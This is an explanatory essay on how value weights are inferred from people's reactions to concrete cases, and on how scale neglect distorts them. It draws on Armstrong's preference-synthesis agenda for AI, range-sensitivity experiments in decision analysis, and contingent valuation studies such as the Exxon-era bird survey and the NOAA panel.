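# Eliciting value weights from reactions to cases when people ignore scale

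## What are value weights, and how can reactions to cases supply them?

A value weight is how much one unit of one value counts against one unit of another in a decision. Anyone who sets a safety budget, writes a cost-benefit analysis, or trains an AI system to make trade-offs on people's behalf relies on such weights, whether or not they are written down. One way to find the weights is to present people with concrete situations and infer the weights from their reactions. Economists do this with surveys about public goods, psychologists with short written scenarios, and AI developers with people's judgments of a model's outputs. A well-known weakness of this method is that reactions often change little when the number of people or animals affected changes a great deal.

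Suppose a highway authority can afford one of two projects on a mountain road. A wildlife underpass would save 400 deer over its lifetime. A crash barrier would prevent 5 serious injuries to drivers. The board accepts both figures and cares about both deer and drivers, but it cannot choose without a value weight, which is an exchange rate between deer and injuries. If preventing one injury is worth saving 100 deer, the barrier is worth 500 deer and is the better project. If preventing one injury is worth saving only 50, the barrier is worth 250 deer and the underpass is better. The break-even weight is 400/5, or 80 deer per injury, so a board that picks the barrier acts as though the weight were above 80, even if no member thinks of a number.

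### Why two values cannot simply be added

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the numbers only rank the outcomes, any other numbers that keep the same order work equally well. On an interval scale, the differences between the numbers can also be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates this with temperature: the difference between 41°C and 43°C is the same as the difference between 27°C and 29°C. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to build such a scale from choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, B's number is halfway between A's and C's.

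Even then, the zero and the unit are not fixed. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $au+b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both record temperature. Changing the zero doesn't affect which option wins, since $b$ adds the same amount to every option, but changing the unit of one function can. Suppose the board's deer function gives the underpass 10 and the barrier 0, while its injury function gives the underpass 0 and the barrier 6. The underpass wins, 10 to 6. If we double every number in the injury function, it still represents the same preferences about injuries, but the barrier now wins, 12 to 10.

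Economists know this problem best from comparisons between people. Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seemed to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to relate their units of utility. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to supply one. They pick a good, which may be abstract, and require that $t$ extra units of it raise everybody's utility by exactly $t$. A utility difference of 3 then means the same for each person. Choosing such a unit fixes a utility function except for its zero. But several goods may qualify, and Caradonna and Raines find that different choices generally produce different rankings of what is best for the group, so choosing among them takes a further economic or ethical reason.

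When one person holds both values, there is more evidence about their relative weights. The same person cares about the deer and the drivers, so an interviewer can ask how the two compare.

### Formulas and judgments

A normalization is a rule that puts several value functions into a common unit so that they can be added or compared. An analyst can impose one by formula, such as by giving each function the same range (min-max normalization) or the same variance. This is outside normalization, because the units come from the analyst and don't depend on what the board thinks about deer.

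The alternative is to get the units from the judgments of the person whose values are being measured. The interviewer describes concrete situations, called cases. "Scale" here always means the quantity at stake in a case, such as 400 deer or 5 injuries, while a "rating scale" is the form the person answers on, such as 0 to 100. Four kinds of question are common. The answers below are those of an invented board member who is unusually consistent.

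| Form | Question | Answer | Deer per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is each result, from 0 (no difference) to 100? | Deer 40, injuries 50 | 0.1 point per deer, 10 per injury: 100 |
| Pairwise judgment | Which is better, saving 400 deer or preventing 5 injuries? | Preventing the injuries | More than 80 |
| Matching question | Saving how many deer would be as good as preventing 5 injuries? | 500 | 100 |
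| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay for each result? | 20 dollars for the deer, 25 for the injuries | 5 cents per deer, 5 dollars per injury: 100 |

Ratings are the easiest reactions to collect, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Dividing a rating of 40 points by 400 deer to get a value per deer makes sense only if the points are equally spaced and zero points means no value. An interval scale has equal spacing but no true zero. If a respondent uses 50 to mean "quite good", the rating shows little more than how they rank that case against others.

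A single pairwise judgment only bounds the weight, and further judgments narrow the range. If the board member would rather save 600 deer than prevent the 5 injuries, the weight lies between 80 and 120. Some interviewers also ask how much better the preferred option is, which gives the strength of the preference as well as its direction. A matching question elicits the exchange rate directly and needs no rating scale, but the respondent has to come up with a number unaided.

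Willingness to pay measures how much people value different goods by how much money they would give up for each. Economists call the method contingent valuation when a survey asks what people would pay for a described public good. A rich respondent may offer more than a poor one for everything, but if wealth raises a person's offers for two goods in the same proportion, the ratio between those offers stays the same.

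In every row, the weight comes from the relation between a reaction and a quantity. The calculation also assumes that the four-hundredth deer counts as much as the first, and that the value of saving deer does not depend on how many drivers are hurt. Anyone who adds up separate utility functions has to make the second assumption, independence between values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a strong one.

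### Whether there is a weight to find

Some philosophers doubt that people have such weights. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that a utility function treats a person's values as always commensurable, or measurable against one another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equal. If the options were equal, a slight improvement to one would make it better, but here the person may still find neither better. A matching question has no correct answer in such a case, although a cooperative respondent will probably still give an answer.

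Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the results against each other as far as the context allows, leaving some pairs of options unranked, and only then decides. On this model, people work out value weights at the second stage. Robert Nozick similarly held in 1981 that making a decision includes assigning weights to reasons. Others cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy go further and hold that people construct their overall preferences when questioned, under the influence of wording and context.

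This seems right about many unfamiliar trade-offs, and few people have a settled view on deer per injury. Elicited weights can still be useful, because the board has to build something, and a weight that its members form while thinking about cases is theirs in a way that a min-max formula is not. But if the interviewer's choice of cases helps create the weight, that choice is part of the measurement, and different cases might have produced a different weight.

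### Armstrong's version of the problem

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned these questions into a problem for AI alignment in 2019. In his research agenda he set out to combine one person's preferences, contradictions included, into a single utility function that an AI could pursue without disaster. He explains the plan in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts from the judgments people make inside their own mental models, because he had helped to prove that an observer cannot infer preferences from behaviour without first assuming something about how rational the person is.

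Armstrong calls these partial preferences because each concerns only a small part of the world. His examples in *Simple and composite partial preferences* include liking one painting more than another and wanting to fund one charity before another. He would elicit them with brief hypothetical situations. In one, ten firefighters could enter Notre-Dame during the fire to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die, and the person is asked whether they should go. The expected toll is one death, so someone who counts deaths in expectation and sends them in values the relic above one life. Armstrong gives this case as an example of a more complex reaction, one that takes some reasoning to reach.

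His first formal definition of a partial preference, in *Partial preferences and models*, compared two fixed settings of the things a person is thinking about, such as walking home or running, while everything else stayed within its normal range. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, he conceded that this definition could not express simple thoughts about quantity, such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". He replaced it with a more general ordering of possible worlds, which can rank a thousand smiles above ten but doesn't specify how much better a thousand is.

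To combine the partial preferences, Armstrong would normalize each one, multiply it by its weight and add:

$$U=\sum_i w_i\,\hat u_i$$

Here $\hat u_i$ is the normalized function for preference $i$, and $w_i$ is how strongly the person feels about it. A value weight in the sense of deer per injury depends on both $w_i$ and the normalization. Suppose a formula makes the whole range of outcomes for deer run from 0 to 1, and the person's feeling about deer has strength 1. Each deer then counts for 1/400 if the range covers 400 deer, but only 1/4,000 if it covers 4,000, even though the feeling is equally strong. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no formula with all the properties one would want. His default at the time set the best outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he interprets most such formulas as measuring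 how much utility a player would give up to take control of the decision.

A later post, *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, relies more on the person's own comparisons. Armstrong had noticed that plain addition counts some judgments twice. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has already implied a preference for A over C, yet stating it as well widens the gap between A and C. So he treats each judgment as a target distance. If judgment $i$ puts outcome $H_i$ above $G_i$ with weight $w_i$, the best utility function is the one that minimizes

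$$\sum_i w_i\bigl(w_i-[U(H_i)-U(G_i)]\bigr)^2$$

With all three judgments at weight 1, the targets conflict because two steps of 1 add up to 2, but the direct comparison of A with C has a target of 1. The best fit makes each step 2/3, which puts A and C 4/3 apart.

This works when a chain of comparisons connects the outcomes. When no chain connects two groups of outcomes, the answers don't determine how the groups' values compare, and Armstrong sets their averages equal by default. He tried this in *Full toy model for preference learning*, on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The robot dislikes seeing eggs move along a conveyor belt but has never compared an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else. The default rule therefore gave some positions on the belt a positive value, which Armstrong found very odd.

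He regarded such rules as stopgaps. He wrote in the agenda that a person's "mental exchange rate" between preferences should ultimately determine how those preferences combine. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he proposes that the AI copy the trade-offs people make, including in situations far from their present ones, and then fit a general formula that smooths out noise and keeps the trends.

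The obvious source for such an exchange rate is people's reactions to cases. After a reader pressed him on the faults of min-max normalization, Armstrong suggested in an online comment that a more natural method might be to turn each utility function into examples and see how intensely people approve or disapprove of them. He added that this would not overcome scope insensitivity, or scale neglect, which means responding little or not at all to the quantity at stake. Scope elasticity is the percentage change in a valuation divided by the percentage change in quantity, so 1 means a proportional response and 0 means no response.

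Averaging answers over many phrasings of a question may not correct for people ignoring scale. The toy robot answers the same question in many phrasings, and Armstrong records the mean and spread of its answers, which is a sensible way to deal with random variation. But if a board member feels as strongly about 400 deer as about 40,000, rewording the question may produce the same feeling each time, and the average will be just as insensitive to the number of deer. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* raised a related worry about models built on survey answers. People have trouble using a rating scale consistently when values span several orders of magnitude, and they may not know it, so the commenter wanted the AI to learn about that difficulty from something other than surveys.

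## What happens to a weight when the judge ignores scale?

Suppose that a person's reaction $R$ to a case depends on the quantity at stake, $q$, in the following way:

$$R=a\,q^{b}$$

The constant $a$ reflects how strongly the person feels about that kind of good, and $b$ is the scope elasticity. Real reactions are messier than this, but the formula captures any degree of scale neglect in a single number. To find out what one unit is worth, the interviewer divides the reaction by the quantity:

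$$\frac{R}{q}=a\,q^{b-1}$$

If $b$ is 1, the exponent is 0 and a unit is worth $a$ in every case. If $b$ is less than 1, the value per unit falls as the case gets bigger. With an elasticity of 0.5, a case 100 times as large produces a reaction 10 times as strong, so each unit seems to be worth a tenth as much. With an elasticity of 0, each unit seems to be worth a hundredth as much.

### Birds and injuries

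Here is an invented example. A respondent rates three results from 0 (no value) to 100.

| Case | Rating | Points per unit | One injury equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing 20 injuries | 80 | 4 per injury | |
| Saving 2,000 birds | 60 | 0.03 per bird | 133 birds |
| Saving 200,000 birds | 66 | 0.00033 per bird | About 12,100 birds |

The respondent has not changed their mind, and rates the larger number of birds higher, as one would hope. But a hundredfold increase in birds raises the rating by only 10%, an elasticity of about 0.02. The value weight therefore depends almost entirely on which bird case the interviewer used, and the second weight is 91 times the first.

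Now suppose the respondent's agency must choose between saving 50,000 birds and preventing 20 injuries. The break-even weight is 2,500 birds per injury. An analyst who had asked about 2,000 birds would recommend saving the birds, and one who had asked about 200,000 would recommend preventing the injuries. Asking about more birds makes each bird count for less, which is a little surprising because a conservation group might use the larger number to impress people.

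The analyst could try to avoid the problem by fitting the power function to both bird ratings and solving for the number of birds that would earn an 80, the same rating as the injuries. The answer is about 2.2 billion birds, or 109 million per injury. But the curve is so flat that if the respondent had rated the larger bird case 67 instead of 66, the answer would have fallen by a factor of nearly seven, to about 330 million birds.

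### Whoever picks the cases picks the weights

With two values, each has its own constant and elasticity. If $B$ stands for birds and $I$ for injuries, the weight of an injury, measured in birds, is

$$W=\frac{a_I\,q_I^{\,b_I-1}}{a_B\,q_B^{\,b_B-1}}$$

Multiplying both quantities by $k$ multiplies the weight by $k^{\,b_I-b_B}$. So if people neglect scale more for one value than for the other, the weight changes even when the interviewer scales both cases by the same factor. Suppose the elasticity for injuries is 0.5, and the interviewer cuts both cases to a quarter of their size, to 500 birds and 5 injuries. The ratings fall to about 58 for the birds and 40 for the injuries, and the weight falls from 133 birds per injury to 69.

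Equal elasticities remove this drift, but not the dependence on cases. If both equal $b$, the formula becomes

$$W=\frac{a_I}{a_B}\left(\frac{q_B}{q_I}\right)^{1-b}$$

The second factor contains only quantities that the interviewer chose. At $b=0$, doubling the number of birds in the question doubles the weight on injuries. An interviewer who wanted the invented respondent to value an injury at 1,000 birds could ask about roughly 15,700 birds. An interviewer who picks round numbers, or copies them from the latest news story, has the same influence without intending to.

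Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found something close to the zero-elasticity case in a 1979 experiment, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes in his review *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997). Respondents expressed the seriousness of various types of death, such as deaths from smoking, as a ratio to a standard amount of money. The standard was $10,000 for some people and $1,000,000 for others. The ratios differed between types of death but not between the two standards, so the implied dollar value of the same death was a hundred times higher with the larger standard.

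Baron (2000) points out in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that a confidence interval does not capture the error that comes from ignoring scale. In his example, a survey on car safety devices, people offered only about 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large. If a reduction of 12 in 100,000 is worth 120 dollars and a reduction of 4 is worth 100, the value per unit of risk is 10 dollars at the larger reduction and 25 at the smaller. If the same pattern continues down to a reduction of 0.44, the value is 156 dollars per unit. For any elasticity below 1, the value per unit rises without limit as the quantity shrinks. Surveying more people would make the estimates at 4 and 12 more precise, but it wouldn't tell the analyst which of the two to use for a project of another size.

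### Why "how important is it?" has no definite answer

Decision analysts, who help organizations choose among options that differ in several respects, often ask for weights directly instead of inferring them from reactions to cases. In the usual procedure, an analyst scores each option on each attribute from 0 for the worst level among the options to 100 for the best, multiplies the scores by importance weights and adds them up. This scoring is min-max normalization again, so the weights have to account for the range it removes. If one unit of an attribute is worth $k$ and the options span $r$ units, the weight must be proportional to $k\times r$, so doubling the range should double the weight relative to the others.

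Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, illustrate this with apartments. Suppose someone values a 20-dollar cut in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. Among the available apartments, the 20 dollars covers 10 of the 100 points for rent, and the 10 miles covers 50 of the 100 points for distance. Rent then needs five times the weight of distance. If the apartments' distances from work varied less, so that the same 10 miles covered all 100 points, rent would need ten times the weight. The weights change because the available apartments differ, even though the person's preferences are the same.

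A question such as "how important are drivers compared with deer?" has no definite answer until someone states how many drivers and how many deer, but people answer such questions readily. In the 1997 review, Baron notes that most people will say confidently that life is more important than money, but feel tricked if an interviewer then asks whether they would spend $100,000 to extend a random patient's life by an hour.

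One possible reply, which Monat (2009) defends in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, is that people have a sensible range in mind even when nobody states one. He imagines a woman who says that saving lives is 10 times as important as saving money, and who is silently thinking of 1 to 1,000 lives and 10,000 to 100,000 dollars. Monat considers her statement entirely justified given those ranges. But if value rises in proportion to quantity, her statement implies that saving 999 lives is worth 10 times 90,000 dollars, or about 900 dollars per life, which she surely doesn't believe. Supplying the range turns her statement into an exchange rate she would reject, which suggests that "10 times as important" wasn't about those quantities.

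### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with psychology students at the University of Southern California. The students weighted six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant. They then repeated the task after the experimenters had widened or narrowed the range of one attribute, such as break-ins per year. The experimenters instructed them to take ranges into account. Twenty students gave usable answers, which yielded 40 revised weights. Only one of the 40 was correct, while 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 did not change.

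The correct changes were small, typically 5 to 15%, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some real sensitivity. A second experiment made the change much larger and the task much simpler. The experimenters told 34 students that gas mileage was twice as important as a car's weight, given three cars that got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon. Then they doubled every mileage figure. The ratio of importance should have risen from 2 to 4, but 24 students said it should not change. Five gave exactly the right answer. Another 35 students read instructions that hinted strongly at a change. Most of those who changed the ratio moved it the wrong way, though Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the wording had confused them.

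Later experiments measured how much people adjust their weights when the range changes. A range sensitivity index of 1 means that a person changes a weight as much as the theory requires, and 0 means no change. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), by von Nitzsch and Weber, compared asking people directly for the ratio between weights with deriving the weights by regression. People adjusted too little under both methods, though the error was smaller with regression. Monat, who collected the published figures, gives a range of 0.17 to 0.75 for this study, with a mean of 0.34. Gedenk and Sattler obtained the same mean in 2005. Von Nitzsch and Weber also tried weights based on whatever range people found intuitive. These were no better, which is some evidence against the idea that people already have a sensible range in mind. Monat objects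 that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people to state the best and worst levels they could imagine.

Fischer used job offers in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Starting salaries ran from 25,000 to 35,000 dollars, and vacation ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Doubling the range of vacation days had almost no effect on the importance people assigned to them, with a range-sensitivity index of 0.12. Methods that made people compare the salary and vacation ranges, including swing weighting, scored between 0.62 and 0.78. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found the same ordering, and found that the analytic hierarchy process, a popular technique that builds weights from pairwise comparisons of importance, did significantly worse than the methods that compare ranges. Pairwise comparison doesn't solve the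 problem if people still compare "safety" with "cost" rather than amounts of each.

These experiments involved students, hypothetical choices and modest changes in range, so the exact indexes may not carry over to a government agency or a hundredfold change. But the direction of the effect is consistent, and practitioners recognize it. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney called neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake", and *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists it among biases that are difficult to correct.

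### Rating whole cases instead

Monat also counts a 1991 study by Beattie and Baron as a failure to adjust, because weights did not respond to range in five of its six experiments. This misreads the study, which measured exchange rates between units, like deer per injury, rather than ratings of importance. Beattie and Baron had people rate whole cases that combined two attributes, such as a basketball team's success and its players' injury rate, and worked out how much of one made up for a change in the other. That rate should stay the same whatever range the cases cover, and it did, except where the attributes were arbitrary numbers such as test scores, whose meaning depends on the spread of scores. If the result held generally, whole-case ratings would avoid the problem with importance weights.

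Unfortunately, exchange rates between attributes don't generally seem to stay the same when the range of cases changes. Mellers and Cooke found in 1994 that they shifted even for an attribute as concrete as an apartment's distance from campus. Baron ran new experiments to resolve the disagreement and came away more pessimistic about whole-case ratings. In one of them, people rated hypothetical purchases that differed in price and travel time, four to a screen. The first two purchases set the range and the last two tested its effect. When the first two differed little in price and a lot in time, people rated the cheaper test purchase 0.30 points higher than the quicker one on a nine-point scale. When the first two differed a lot in price and less in time, people rated the quicker test purchase 0.34 points higher. The test purchases were the same in both conditions, so the other cases on the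 screen changed how much people would pay to save time.

The price of an item also affected how much people valued their time. In another of Baron's experiments, people said how much they would pay for an item at a store 30 minutes away instead of one 90 minutes away. They valued the hour saved at about $16 when buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when buying a $270 television. They seem to have judged the extra cost as a proportion of the price, even though the driving time saved was the same.

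Other choices by the analyst also affect the weights. If an analyst splits the risk of sexually transmitted disease into AIDS and other diseases, for example, people tend to give the two parts more weight in total than they gave the whole. In an experiment with 320 people, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*) found that the analyst's starting point could change both the value function for an attribute and the overall value of the options. Such choices could influence even someone who takes every quantity into account.

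### When a wrong weight changes the decision

A wrong weight can still lead to the right choice. When cases differ only in the amount of a single value, scale neglect preserves their order as long as the elasticity is above 0 and the answers aren't too noisy. The invented respondent still ranks 200,000 birds above 2,000, so an agency that only had to choose among bird projects could use the ratings safely. A choice between birds and injuries is also unaffected if the analyst undervalues both by the same factor, but the error would matter if the agency compared either one with its cost in dollars.

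When two values conflict, the error changes the decision only if it moves the weight past the break-even point. Suppose an agency must choose between a project that saves 2,000 birds and one that prevents 20 injuries. The break-even weight is 100 birds per injury. Both 133 and 12,100 are above that, so the agency prevents the injuries either way. The selection of cases decides the outcome only when the break-even weight is between 133 and 12,100.

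In the apartment and gas-plant experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found that the students' faulty weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases. They explain this by the flatness of such scoring models near their maximum, where modest changes in the weights rarely alter which option comes first. This is reassuring about errors of 5 to 15%, the size seen in the experiment, but offers little reassurance about a 91-fold error.

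Even a moderate error can reverse a decision when options are nearly tied on a heavily weighted attribute. Monat gives an example with three cars. The Accord costs 16,100 dollars, the Saturn 16,000 and the Cavalier 15,900, and the Accord is better than the other two on mileage, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other attributes 0.1 each. Scoring the prices from 0 to 10 spreads a 200-dollar difference across the whole scale, and the Cavalier wins by 7.0 to the Accord's 3.0. If the buyer adjusted the weights fully for the narrow price range, the weight on price would drop to about 0.18 and the Accord would win easily. With an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the weight on price drops only to about 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

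## How little do people's offers to pay vary with scale?

Economists have argued about scale neglect since the 1980s, mostly over contingent valuation surveys, and much of the argument has concerned oil spills. A spill on a remote coast may upset people who will never go there. Economists call their loss nonuse value, or passive-use value. A US federal appeals court ruled in 1989 that governments could claim for this loss if they could measure it reliably. Nobody buys or sells nonuse value, so a survey is usually the only way to measure it. If households offer as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, the polluter's lawyers can reasonably question what the survey's figure means.

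### The Ontario lakes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised the problem at a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop in 1984. A short telephone survey had asked Toronto residents how much extra tax they would pay to maintain fish stocks, either in all of Ontario's lakes or only in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Kahneman presented a graph of the offers and argued that people were expressing ideological rather than economic values. In 1992 he and Jack Knetsch described the offers for the whole province as "only slightly higher" than those for the small area, and the example later appeared in textbooks on cost-benefit analysis and decision science.

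In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), Carson, an economist who defends contingent valuation, read the amounts off the graph. Offers for all of Ontario were about 50% higher than those for Muskoka, which Carson objects is clearly more than slight. Neither publication had reported a statistical test.

That is a fair point about wording, but whether 50% is a weak response depends on how many more lakes there were to protect. A 50% increase would mean a scope elasticity of about 0.18 if Ontario had ten times as many lakes as Muskoka, and about 0.09 if it had a hundred times as many. The offers rose, but probably by a far smaller proportion than the number of lakes.

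### The bird survey

The best-known study began after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected the government to base part of its damages claim on a contingent valuation survey, and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the method. The economists (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues) published their experiments in 1992 as *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*.

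Exxon stood to gain if the method failed. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, says in a foreword to the 2010 edition that they chose their questions without pressure or guidance from the company. William Desvousges recalls in his preface that the team was responding to a list of research ideas from Exxon, whose staff commented on every aspect of the work. He also says he had expected the bird survey to pass its test, and that the result surprised him.

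The team wanted a subject less emotional than the spill. They chose migratory waterfowl that die after landing in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, one of the four main migration routes across the United States. In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers in two Georgia malls, and 1,205 people filled in a questionnaire about the birds. Georgia lies outside the flyway, so few respondents were likely to watch or hunt these birds.

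About 400 people completed each of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds that died in the ponds each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each version also described the number as a share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl, using the phrases "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" respectively. Respondents read about a possible federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent those deaths.

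The researchers excluded 350 answers and kept 855. Of the excluded respondents, 206 gave no number, and 95 offered nothing for reasons the team took as protest, such as a belief that the oil companies should pay. Another 18 made offers the team considered unrealistic, nearly all of them above a quarter of the household's income. The other 31 were outliers that had too much influence on the statistical analysis.

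| Birds saved each year | Answers kept | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The mean offer rises by 10% when the number of birds rises a hundredfold. That is an elasticity of 0.02, the same as for the invented respondent who rated 2,000 and 200,000 birds. These offers imply that one bird is worth 91 times as much in the first version as in the third.

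Desvousges and colleagues also estimated the means with statistical models that adjusted for differences between respondents. One model gave $59, $59 and $71. Another, which fitted less well, gave $81, $80 and $123, for an elasticity of about 0.09. Most of the differences between the means were not statistically significant, but the team calculated that those in the first model would have been if the samples had been at least twice as large. A bigger survey might therefore have passed the test with the same means, even though those means imply that one bird is worth 83 times as much in the smallest case as in the largest.

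In a companion survey on oil spills, people offered a mean of $144 a year for response centers that would limit the damage from spills under 50,000 gallons. Another group offered $95 for a program that included those centers and also dealt with larger spills. Carson points out that the questionnaire listed the share of damage prevented as 90% for small spills but only 75% for large ones, which may have made the larger program look less effective. This is a flaw in the design, but it hardly explains why people would pay less for a program that included everything in the smaller one.

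### Carson's reanalysis of the birds

Carson has other complaints about the bird survey. Many respondents were young, they filled in the form themselves in a shopping mall, and their offers bore little relation to their other answers. A few very large offers also made the means erratic. Using data that excluded the highest and lowest 10% of offers, he found a statistically significant rise of about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the bird population saved, from a base of about $47.

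That response is real but small. On the fitted line, the offer for 200,000 birds is about 35 to 40% higher than the offer for 2,000, an elasticity of about 0.07. Carson himself concedes that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts evidence from a quick mall survey at all.

Carson had more success with a study by David Schkade and John Payne, who gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The mean offers for the three versions were $84, $62 and $122, and Schkade and Payne found no significant difference. Carson used a test that, unlike theirs, took into account the order of the versions by number of birds. He also took logarithms to reduce the influence of the largest offers, and he found a significant increase. His equation implies that a typical offer rises from about $22 for 2,000 birds to about $43 for 200,000.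 So in the more favorable of the two bird studies, as analyzed by a defender of the method, people offer about twice as much for a hundred times as many birds.

### Same people or different people

In an external scope test, researchers ask different people about different quantities and compare the groups, as in the bird survey. In an internal test, they ask each person about several quantities. Internal tests are cheaper, and people nearly always pass them by offering more for larger quantities. Critics say this proves little, because someone who has just offered $20 for one lake knows that the offer for five lakes should be higher.

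The two kinds of test can give very different results, as in another telephone survey that Kahneman and Knetsch published in 1992. One group said what they would pay for better environmental services, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. Their mean answers were $136, $29 and $14. Another group, asked about rescue equipment and personnel from the start, offered $123. The first group's offer for the broad good was nearly ten times its offer for the narrow one, but almost the same as the second group's offer for the narrow one.

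Carson doesn't accept this as evidence of scale neglect. The first group had little reason to think that "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, so the external comparison may not have been between a whole and its part. He adds that economic theory predicts lower offers for goods that come late in a sequence, since people have already committed money to other things that may serve as substitutes. Both points seem reasonable, but they don't help an analyst who needs a value weight, because the offer for the same equipment is $14 or $123 depending on where it comes in the interview.

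Carson also denies that people in internal tests simply raise their offers to look consistent. His example is a study of Mono Lake in California, where respondents valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would have toppled many of the tufa towers, the mineral columns the lake is famous for. They were clearly paying attention to what each rise would do. But the loss of the towers made the third rise different in kind as well as size, so the example is weaker evidence that people attend to numbers alone.

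In his 2010 foreword, Boyle criticizes external tests because respondents see only one quantity and have nothing to compare it with, whereas shoppers in a market can compare alternatives. He notes that some economists have since turned to choice experiments, which show several options together and have sometimes found a stronger response to scale. An external test is still the relevant one for any method that has people judge each case alone.

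### The government panel

After the Alaska spill, Congress required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills. To find out whether it could rely on contingent valuation, NOAA appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel published its conclusions in Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*.

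The panel expected people in the bird survey to value additional birds less than the first ones, but found it hard to see how the value could fall to nothing after 2,000 birds when people had offered a substantial sum for those. It also acknowledged the defense that "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" may have sounded much the same to respondents. The panel insisted on consistency because nonuse value has no market price, so an analyst cannot check whether $80 is right, only whether it fits with people's other answers.

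Arrow and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a careful survey could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages if it met strict conditions. Respondents should vote on a stated tax rather than name their own figure, preferably in a face-to-face interview, and the survey's designers would have to prove its reliability. The panel would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Asking each person about several sizes of accident would be an easy way to meet this condition, but the panel rejected it because it might make the answers differ without making them realistic.

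The report did not say how much response would be adequate, and many economists took the condition to mean a statistically significant difference between groups. Members of the panel corrected them in 1994 (quoted in Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020, *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*). They said that a survey is unreliable if its estimates are "implausibly unresponsive" to scale, and that any purely statistical definition of adequacy depends "foolishly" on the sample size. The correction was sensible, but it did not say what a plausible response would be.

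The panel also suggested a way to rely less on absolute amounts. Market researchers had found surveys better at measuring how much people want one product relative to another than at predicting how much they will buy. So the government could carefully value a few standard spills, and researchers could later survey people on whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than a standard one.

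### More than thirty studies that found a response

In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman wrote that they knew of no quantitative tests of scale neglect apart from Kahneman's and those Exxon had paid for. They thought contingent valuation failed because people had no real preferences about the goods it asked them to value. Carson replied with a list of more than 30 studies. In each, separate groups had valued different amounts or versions of a good, and at least one difference between groups was statistically significant. The goods included pesticide risks on grapefruit, debris on distant beaches, waiting times in Britain's National Health Service and numbers of road deaths avoided. By his count, nonuse value was thought to be important in 19 of the studies.

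The list even includes one of the Exxon-funded experiments. Diamond and colleagues had asked separate groups about three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres, and found no significant difference between the offers. Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalyzed the data with the areas in order of size and found that the offers rose with acreage. In the same experiment, people offered a mean of $28.54 to protect the largest of the three areas and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas. They offered nearly three times as much money for about ten times as much land, an elasticity of about 0.44.

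Carson attributes findings that offers didn't vary with scale to small samples, poor questionnaires, hurried interviews and doubts about whether large programs would work. In a survey on Kentucky horse farms, for example, people offered less to preserve all the farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. A pilot study on information about toxins in sport fish found no difference between offers for a full and a partial program. A difference appeared after the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand.

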